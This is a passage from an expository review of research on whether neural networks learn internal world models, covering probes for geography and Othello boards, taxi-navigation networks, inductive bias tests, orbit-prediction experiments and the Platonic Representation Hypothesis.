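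A probe might use clues in the place names themselves, since a town called San Giovanni is probably in Italy. But spelling alone wouldn't explain why larger models trained on more text did much better than smaller ones trained on less.

A more serious worry is that the geography might have come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has one feature for each country and nothing else about location. A probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples, then place every French town at the centre of France. It would score well even though the model had no information about where countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out entirely. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Leaving out the country raised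 the largest model's error from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random predictions.

The probes got worse but stayed well above chance. They tended to put the country left out of their training in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and accept that it might instead represent a hierarchy of features such as continent and region. Earlier researchers had also recovered rough relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together in text alone. A model can therefore learn some of the map from the statistics of language.

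For *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Michael Lepori and colleagues at Brown University looked for a less concrete kind of knowledge by giving language models sentences about cooling a drink with ice (commonplace), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsense). According to the university's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, directions in the models' activations separated even improbable from impossible events with about 85% accuracy. These directions began to appear in models with more than 2 billion weights. They also matched people's uncertainty, giving each category a probability of about 50% when survey respondents split evenly between calling an event improbable and impossible.

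Lepori interprets this as evidence that the models encode something like the causal constraints of the world. The agreement with people is striking, but the directions could track either what can happen or how people write about it. People rarely describe cooling drinks with fire, and when they do it is probably in jokes or stories. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing impossible events that people often write about, such as time travel, and possible events that hardly anyone mentions.

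Probes have found three-dimensional structure in vision models. El Banani and colleagues (2024) trained probes on several large, frozen image networks to estimate the depth and orientation of visible surfaces. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, did well, while CLIP did poorly. But even the better networks struggled to match points on an object across widely different views, so they seem to have encoded the visible surface more reliably than the whole object.

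### When the task is to predict everything

Nobody trained models such as Llama-2 to draw maps, but predicting text perfectly would require them to keep information about where places are. A perfect predictor must distinguish two inputs whenever any continuation is more likely after one than after the other, so a fact about the world is surplus to the task only if it never changes the probability of any continuation. The location of Lyon is not surplus, because it affects how people complete sentences about the drive from Lyon to Paris. It is hard to think of any fact people might write about that would be surplus.

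Training can favor keeping geographic information even when the very next word has nothing to do with geography. In models like Llama-2, later predictions draw on the activations for earlier words, so training adjusts the activations for "Lyon" to help predict whatever follows. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly write that a model is "incentivized to produce a representation suitable for addressing any future possible context".

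Some networks are trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures. Predicting the hidden half of a chair perfectly would require information about its shape, the position of the lamp and the direction of the camera, along with whatever is predictable about the file compression and sensor noise. Because the task requires nearly everything, it doesn't favour facts about objects over facts about the dataset. Training a network to match altered copies of a picture, by contrast, favours discarding whatever the alterations change. If engineers randomly change the colours, for instance, colour becomes less useful for matching, and a network that keeps it precisely has kept information its task didn't need.

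Real language models don't predict perfectly, so one could ask what a model needs to know to reach its actual accuracy. Suppose knowing the location of a minor bridge saves 5 bits on one word in ten million. The average saving is half a millionth of a bit per word, and a network with limited capacity may predict better if it learns something else. This fits the low R² for places in New York City, most of which were obscure, and its rise from 0.22 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.36 in the largest.

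To find out whether a model needs a piece of information in this sense, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest model whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19" and fixed the unit at different values, which alone could change the predicted decade. The model was apparently using the date. But predicting text is the task it was trained on, so if it uses dates to do that, the task gives it a reason to learn them. For models trained this broadly, evidence that they use a fact therefore counts against the claim that they learned more than they needed.

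No matter how broad the task is, how the network organises the information is still an open question. A model could predict the same sentences about Lyon from thousands of separate associations or from something organised like a map. Researchers can use a probe to recover the board position from a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, but the probe's success also doesn't determine which kind of organisation produced the moves.

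## Whether networks draw on a model of the world when they learn a new task

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The network received only lists of squares, without a board or the rules. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have simply memorised games, because a second network, trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

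Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's activations. A probe with a hidden layer identified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains that the network represents a disc by whether it belongs to the current player, not by its colour. To identify a disc as black, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes trained to identify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead were right up to 99.6% of the time.

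To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while those made before the change averaged 2.68. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network can't have been recalling similar games. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result by adding a single vector at each layer.

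However, the internal board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board.

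These experiments are strong evidence that a network can build a model of its small world and use it. But the network used the model for its source task, where the board determines which moves are legal. The experiments don't show whether it would also use the model to learn a new task.

### Directions through Manhattan

One way to test a network slightly beyond its source task is to disturb that task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state of a ride is the taxi's current intersection, one of 4,580, and its destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random routes. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and the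 network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places.

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and any column with room is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

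Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which they call *compression*. They took two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. A network with the true map would score 1. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The last four columns show the share of routes that stayed legal at different detour rates:

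| Routes in training | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of routes should contain at least one. About a third of the routes failed, so the first network seems to have recovered from hardly any of its detours, even though a probe could usually read its position.

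The third network did much better. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games did well on tests of this kind, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random routes and random games lead to situations that experts avoid, so a network must capture more of the map or the rules to predict them. This fits the theorems of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent must have a model only if its goals are varied enough.

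Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the third network was far from recovering the street map. When they tried to draw the map its routes implied, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same network and reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They found a direction in its activations for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used these directions, they took taxis one move from their destination and replaced the encoded position with another intersection, also one move away but on a different side. The network chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

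They attribute the failures to the way the network stores its map, which is otherwise good. About 4,500 intersections share a layer with 1,600 activations, and most of the variation lies in 244 dimensions, so many of the directions that represent intersections overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would have been legal there.

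If this is right, strengthening the signal for the correct position should help, and it partly did. The share of rides that reached their destination despite hostile detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So a lost position explains some of the failures, but the rest may have other causes, or the correction may have been too crude.

The defence also doesn't apply to every network. In a network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections passed the same reading test, and the streets between them were hard to recover too. The earlier probe's 91% on shortest routes was an average over positions in rides, so the probe may still have done poorly at less common intersections. Networks can therefore fail on detours either because they can't reliably use their map or because they have hardly learned one.

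### Measuring how a network extends a few examples

Detours test a taxi-navigation network on the same task it trained on. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues designed a test of inductive bias that uses new tasks. If a network relies on a model of the world, it should generalize from a few examples of a new task according to the state of that world.

Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows when there are finitely many states:

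1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 inputs and label each according to its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on these examples.
4. Record the copy's answers to other inputs.
5. Repeat all this 100 times with new random labels, and compare the answers.

Two scores summarise the result. Let m_D(x) be the answer to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) the state of x, as before. Before rescaling, they are

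R-IB = the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′);

D-IB = 1 − the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

The first measures whether the network gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and the second measures whether it distinguishes between different states.

One of the worlds that Vafa and colleagues used is a line of five positions. A marker starts at position 1, and each input is a list of moves to the right, to the left, or staying put. Consider three inputs:

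- A is "right, left, right", which ends at position 2.
- B is "right, stay", which also ends at position 2.
- C is "right, right", which ends at position 3.

Suppose four datasets label positions 2 and 3 as 1 and 1, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0 and 0. A network that bases its answers on position gives A and B the same answer in all four cases. It gives A and C the same answer in two of the four, as expected for states with unrelated labels. A network that bases its answers on the last move gives A and C the same answer every time, because both end in "right", and it may give A and B different answers. It would therefore do badly on both scores.

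Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both scores because a network that gave the same answer to every input would respect the state perfectly but wouldn't distinguish any states.

They tested five network designs. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that process a sequence one item at a time, the two Mamba designs are newer relatives of these, and the transformer is the design behind most language models. Each cell below gives the score of an untrained network, which learned the same small datasets from random weights, followed by the score after pretraining on legal sequences of moves:

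| Design | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

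On the line, pretraining clearly helped every design to respect the state, though the scores were still well below 1 and were higher on shorter lines. The results were worse on Othello, where pretraining helped four designs to respect the state but not the transformer, and made all five worse at distinguishing boards. Yet after pretraining, the networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time.

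The fall in D-IB on Othello is hard to interpret, because the score assumes that different boards should get unrelated answers. Suppose a network represents the board perfectly, with a separate feature for each square. After 100 examples, it will probably give the same answer to two boards that differ in one disc, since nearly all their features agree. This counts as a failure under D-IB, even though separate features are what help a network carry over what it learns from triangles to squares. A network with an unrelated code for every board would score better.

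R-IB doesn't have this problem. If a network's answer depends only on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board must get the same answer, however the network encodes the board. A score of 0.70 therefore shows that the answers also depended on something else, such as the order of the moves. More examples didn't fix this, since the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 when Vafa and colleagues raised the number of examples from 10 to 500.

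### Boards with the same legal moves

To see which boards the networks confuse, Vafa and colleagues then computed D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The source task doesn't require a network to tell apart boards with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different moves, and the other four designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, some predicted boards were wrong but had exactly the right legal moves.

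This looks like good evidence that the networks learned little more about the board than their source task required. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that compared boards square by square might show a similar gap. The same problem applies to the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves but are also closer together than the two ends are.

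Beckmann and colleagues add a different reason for caution, which is that grouping intersections by their legal turns is compatible with having a detailed map. In their taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for its own group than to that of any other group. Yet the network could tell nearly all of them apart. The grouping may even protect the network, because a small error about the taxi's position then usually leads to a turn that is legal anyway. In a smaller network that they followed through training, the groups appeared before the individual intersections.

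Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging whether black or white has more discs. Pretraining improved accuracy on all three tasks for all five designs. In that example, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. So a network can draw on what it learned about the board without treating the board as the only thing that matters. Networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on these tasks, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and there were few networks to compare.

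### From orbits to gravity

Othello's board summarizes past moves rather than being a hidden cause of them, so a harder test is whether a network finds the law that generated its data. Vafa and colleagues took their example from the history of physics. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other things. The force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

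Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems, using 10 million sequences of positions that contained 20 billion tokens in total. The network predicted the planets' positions well. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that repeated each planet's last position. Its R² was above 0.9999, but this is weaker evidence, because planets move so little between observations that the repeating program would score at least 0.998.

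They then looked for Newton's law in three ways. First, they gave the network 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Because these labels aren't just 0 or 1, they used a more general form of the probe, which measures how well the network's answer to one input predicts its answer to another. They compared the result with that of a model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

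In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values as examples. Its predictions were poor.

In the third, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used *symbolic regression* to search for a formula that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

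The check shows that a learner that had the state could do the task. The safer conclusion is that no single simple law described what the network did, not that the network contained five laws of gravity. When predictions are poor, a search for a formula will partly fit their errors, which vary from one sample to the next.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment with three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, but did not say that these values were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other times were mostly poor. The models were trained on text that explains Newton's law, so their failure shows that a network can contain a law and still not apply it to a new set of numbers.

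### An answer from Stanford

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed for specific reasons that engineers can fix. The first is how it encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own vector of random numbers. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite sides of the solar system, so the network had to learn from data which positions are close together.

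The network learned only a rough map of space. A linear probe that Liu and colleagues fitted to the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Since gravity depends on distance, a network with such a poor map could hardly compute it. Dividing the coordinates into fewer intervals gave a much better map. Another solution was to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and add a little noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors.

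But an accurate map of space didn't produce Newton's law either. What the network computed depended on how many earlier positions it received. Liu and colleagues compared networks by fitting linear probes for two sets of quantities:

| Positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |
| The last 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |

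One can see why two positions lead to forces. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 0 to 3 in one step. Without any force it would reach 6 in the next step. If it actually reaches 5.9, the force accounts for the missing 0.1. A network that receives the positions 0 and 3 can easily compute the 6, so what remains for it to learn is the 0.1. With 100 positions it has another option, which is to work out the ellipse and continue along it.

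By using two positions, Liu and colleagues made the source task come close to requiring the force. The experiment therefore doesn't show a network learning deeper structure than its task needs.

They also found that the networks with longer contexts predicted future positions more accurately. An estimate based on 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them, while a method that uses two points passes each error on to the next step. Engineers normally choose the network that predicts best, which here would be the one that follows Kepler. Better prediction, even on new orbits, therefore does not show that a network has found the cause of its data. The researchers knew that two positions was the right context length only because they already knew Newton's law.

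It also complicates the idea that the first network learned something shallow. Ellipses are real features of planetary motion. If the star's mass is known, an ellipse and a planet's place on it determine the planet's velocity, so the two descriptions contain nearly the same information. But they make different tasks easy. A readout on ellipse features could quickly learn to predict a planet's greatest distance from its star, but it would be of little use if a second star passed by and bent the orbit. A network that computed forces might need only to add another force.

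The same point applies to the inductive bias probe. A simple function of velocity can be a complicated function of an ellipse's size and shape. A network that described orbits as Kepler did, by their ellipses, might therefore fail a test based on Newton's state variables, such as velocity, even though it had learned something true and fairly general.

Liu and colleagues' reply has two limits. First, all the planets in their main dataset orbit a star of the same mass, so the force depends only on position, and the results don't show whether a network could learn how force varies with mass. Second, their evidence comes from probes. They didn't fine-tune the two-position network on a few force values and check whether it generalized correctly from them, the test the original network failed. A linear readout should do well on that task, given an R² of 0.999, but fine-tuning a whole network doesn't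 always make it use the information that is easiest to read out.

### Why probes and fine-tuning can disagree

In the Othello experiments, probes recover almost the whole board and interventions show that the network uses it, yet fine-tuned networks don't reliably treat the same board in the same way. The networks in the two sets of experiments weren't identical, but a more general explanation is that the methods test different things. A probe is trained on labels for a property, so it tests whether that property can be read out, whereas fine-tuning tests which properties the network uses when several would fit the training data.

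A network's activations can contain a feature that a readout trained on a new task barely uses. For example, the activations might contain two features that both predict the labels of a small dataset perfectly, with one varying ten times as much as the other. If a linear readout is trained from zero weights, the first training step gives each feature a weight in proportion to its size, so the larger feature gets ten times the weight. Each feature contributes its size multiplied by its weight, so the larger one then affects the answer a hundred times as much. On new inputs where the features disagree, the readout will follow the larger one, even though a probe trained on the smaller feature's own labels would still find that feature.

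If the board is a smaller feature than the order of moves, probes will succeed and R-IB will be low. The amount of data adds to the difference in results, because Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training examples, while the inductive bias probe normally uses 100.

For someone interested in transfer, this counts in favour of fine-tuning tests. A state that a network keeps but doesn't use when it learns from few examples can't explain why it learns from few examples. But these tests can also miss a usable state, because they change the network while measuring it. A new output layer with random weights initially sends partly arbitrary corrections to the layers below, so the network could lose some of that state during the test. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises this objection for physics.

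Researchers could check for such damage by running the inductive bias probe twice, once with fine-tuning and once with frozen features and a small readout. If predictions from the frozen version were much more consistent with the state, fine-tuning probably caused the damage. If both versions failed, the network probably never represented the state in a form it could easily use for a new task.

A network may also score poorly because it can't apply a good model in the situations tested. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large taxi network with one about a quarter as wide, also trained on random routes. Positions were equally easy to read from both, but the smaller one reached its destination on 77.5% of rides with hostile detours, compared with 63.1% for the larger. A researcher who looked only at behaviour could easily conclude that the smaller network had the better map.

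### Using transfer to identify an algorithm

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, propose using transfer to find out how a network computes its answers. They measure how quickly the network learns a range of other tasks, and call the result its transfer learning profile. The usual approach is to look for a part of the network that corresponds to each part of a suspected algorithm, but those parts may be too entangled to find.

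In one experiment, networks sorted pictures of ellipses that varied in area, colour and circularity. The correct class depended on a weighted sum of these properties. Some networks had separate detectors for area and circularity, while others had detectors that responded to both together.

Transfer could reveal which algorithm a network uses. Suppose the source task is to say whether an ellipse's area plus its circularity exceeds 10. One network computes the two numbers separately and then adds them, while another computes only the sum, and both give the same answers. Both are then trained to say whether the area alone exceeds 5. The first network already computes the area, so it should learn quickly. The second has the same sum for an ellipse with area 7 and circularity 4 as for one with area 4 and circularity 7, so it has to learn to measure area. If the new task is instead to say whether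 the sum exceeds 12, both should learn it quickly. How quickly a network learns each of these tasks therefore identifies its algorithm, though no single task would.

Morrison and colleagues report that the standard methods, including probes, didn't reveal the difference between the two types of network. They found the same in a simpler experiment, where networks used different algorithms to compute the same arithmetic function. If this holds up, transfer can detect differences in organisation that probes miss. But the work is a conference abstract on small artificial tasks, and they say their experiment with natural pictures is still in progress.

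Learning speed also depends on things other than the algorithm. Maennel and colleagues found that pretraining on random labels can make a network learn faster, although it teaches the network nothing about what the pictures show. An overall speed advantage is therefore poor evidence for any particular algorithm. Researchers instead need to work out beforehand which tasks a network would learn relatively fast or slowly under each candidate algorithm, and then check which pattern it shows. If two algorithms would produce the same pattern, researchers can't tell them apart until they find a task on which the two differ.

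## Whether learned structure is the same across networks and unified within one

Tests on a single network can't easily show whether its structure comes from the world or from the details of its training. Comparing networks might help, because if networks with different designs, data and tasks all learned the same structure, the world would be an obvious candidate for its source.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks infer the reality that produced them.

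### Comparing neighbours

Two networks may have different numbers of units that respond to different things, so researchers can't compare them unit by unit. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network treats as similar. For each item i in a sample of n, let N_A(i) be the k items whose activations in network A are closest to those of i, and N_B(i) the same for network B. The agreement between the networks is the average over all items of

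|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers give one a set of pictures and the other their captions, then measure what share of each item's k nearest neighbours the two networks have in common. If the ten pictures nearest to a lighthouse and the ten captions nearest to its caption have two items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The average score over all n items is 1 if both networks always pick the same neighbours, and about k/(n − 1) if they pick at random.

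Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision networks, those that transferred well to more tasks agreed more with one another. They then used pictures and captions from Wikipedia to compare vision networks with networks trained only on text. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. But the score reached only 0.16, meaning the networks shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

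### From agreement to reality

They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. But networks could converge for these reasons on something other than reality, so Huh and colleagues add a formal argument about an idealised world:

1. The world is a series of separate events, and each sensor gives every kind of event its own distinct record.
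2. A network learns to distinguish records that occur close together in time from records paired at random. In the best solution, the similarity between records a and b is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], plus a constant.
3. Since the sensors lose nothing, the records have the same probabilities as the events.
4. So a network that sees the events and a network that reads about them learn the same similarities.

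Suppose a dog is present at 10% of moments, a lead at 10%, and both at 4%. If they were independent, both would be present at only 1% of moments. The actual rate is four times that, so their similarity is log 4 in both pictures and text.

The third step fails for real captions, because a writer who mentions the dog but rarely the lead changes the probabilities. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof needs lossless records, and suggest that the information two sources share limits how far networks can agree. In support of this, they found that more detailed captions increased agreement. Even with lossless records, though, the networks recover only which events occur together, which is not enough to identify causes. A fall in a barometer's reading, for example, often precedes a storm without causing it.

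Philosophical critics make a similar point. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, but argues that the hypothesis doesn't yet justify saying that they recover the structure of reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated.

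### Correcting for chance

The measurements can also overstate how similar two networks are. A common alternative to counting neighbours is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two networks' full tables of similarities between items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide networks get high CKA scores by chance. Its analysis implies a score of roughly d/(n + d) for random, unrelated activations of width d on n items. With 1,024 items and a width of 4,096, two networks with nothing in common would score about 0.8. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

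To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. If τ is the score that 95% of shuffles stay below, a raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. With τ at 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language network's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

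*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison varies two things at once. Counting neighbours looks at local relations and ignores distances, while CKA looks at the whole sample and uses distances. The paper therefore introduces a measure that looks at the whole sample but ignores distances. For each network, it builds a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the least total length. It then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This agreement also grew with capability after correction for chance, but it weakened when the lengths of the shared links had to match.

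Much of their tree reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree, so agreement about near neighbours alone would produce a good deal of overlap. The stricter length tests are so strict that two networks could have fairly similar geometry and still fail. A shared link counts as exp(−|log ratio of the lengths| / τ), where τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, but as less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

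### Enlarging the sample

Agreement about neighbours also depends on how many items there are to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may simply be another vehicle, because the sample contains nothing closer. Among millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the comparison with much larger collections, using the vision network DINOv2 and a language network:

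| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Agreement within pairs of vision networks, and within pairs of language networks, stayed far more stable as the collection grew, so the drop isn't just a flaw in the measure. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number. The original test compared about the same share, since ten items are about 1% of 1,024. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give among 15 million items, so the two networks do share something, which Koepke and colleagues argue is coarse structure such as broad categories.

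Their tests on ImageNet suggest that vision and language networks agree only partly, but it is less clear where they disagree. They ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. Across all pairs, vision and language networks agreed only 51–58% as well as good vision networks agreed with each other. Within single categories, the figure was 77–85%. For the average positions of the categories, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar vision networks. Agreement within categories therefore isn't clearly worse than agreement between them. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100–250 words.

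Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. It partly had on benchmarks close to text prediction. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the original trend predicted the newer models' agreement with vision networks less accurately than guessing their average agreement would have. The vision networks stayed the same in this test, so we can't tell what would happen if they improved too.

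### Agreement among scientific models

Scientific models are a useful comparison because physics constrains what they have to predict. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some took strings of chemical symbols as input, and others took the positions of atoms in space. The better a materials model predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. The representations of models that used strings also partly resembled those of models that used atomic positions.

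Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, but some of their other results suggest other reasons for the similarity. On familiar kinds of materials, models resembled each other most when they had the same training data, even if their designs differed. On unfamiliar molecules, models with similar designs clustered together. Nearly all the models performed poorly on these molecules, yet their representations were very similar and lacked information needed for the task, so networks can also resemble each other because they are missing the same information.

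### Shared world or shared training

The rival explanation of convergence is that networks resemble each other because their training data and designs are similar. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap in data and in tasks separately. To vary only the task, they used the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but changed the labels. One network was trained to identify the shape and another the digit, or both were also trained to identify the colour. Networks with more overlap in either data or tasks had more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect.

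Some similarity may not require learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had higher CKA than trained ones, and attributes much of the apparent convergence to design. Part of the apparent convergence may also come from CKA itself, given what Gröger and colleagues found about width.

Other evidence counts against the rival explanation. Mahner, Lam and Pereira (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision networks' representations into a small set of dimensions, and checked which dimensions recurred across networks. Differences in design, training data, objective, size and performance didn't explain which dimensions recurred. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on what the pictures showed. This is good evidence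 that no single design or dataset is responsible. But if all the networks learned from photographs that people chose to take, comparing the networks can't show how those choices affected what they learned.

A cleaner test needs a world that the researcher controls. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the positions of 5,075 real cities and seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle they form with a third. The networks received city codes and the answers, but never the coordinates. Networks that each learned a single task developed quite different representations. When each network learned two or three tasks, the representations became much more similar, even between networks with no task in common, and similarity (CKA) levelled off at around 0.85 in most of the layers measured. This fits the idea that the more tasks a network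 must learn, the fewer representations will work.

Park's networks all had the same design, though, and used the same codes and question formats. To separate a shared world from shared training, one could add a second world in which the cities keep their codes but move to random positions. Consider three networks:

- X is a transformer that learns distances and areas on the real map.
- Y has a different design and learns angles and directions on the real map.
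- Z is a transformer that learns distances and areas on the scrambled map.

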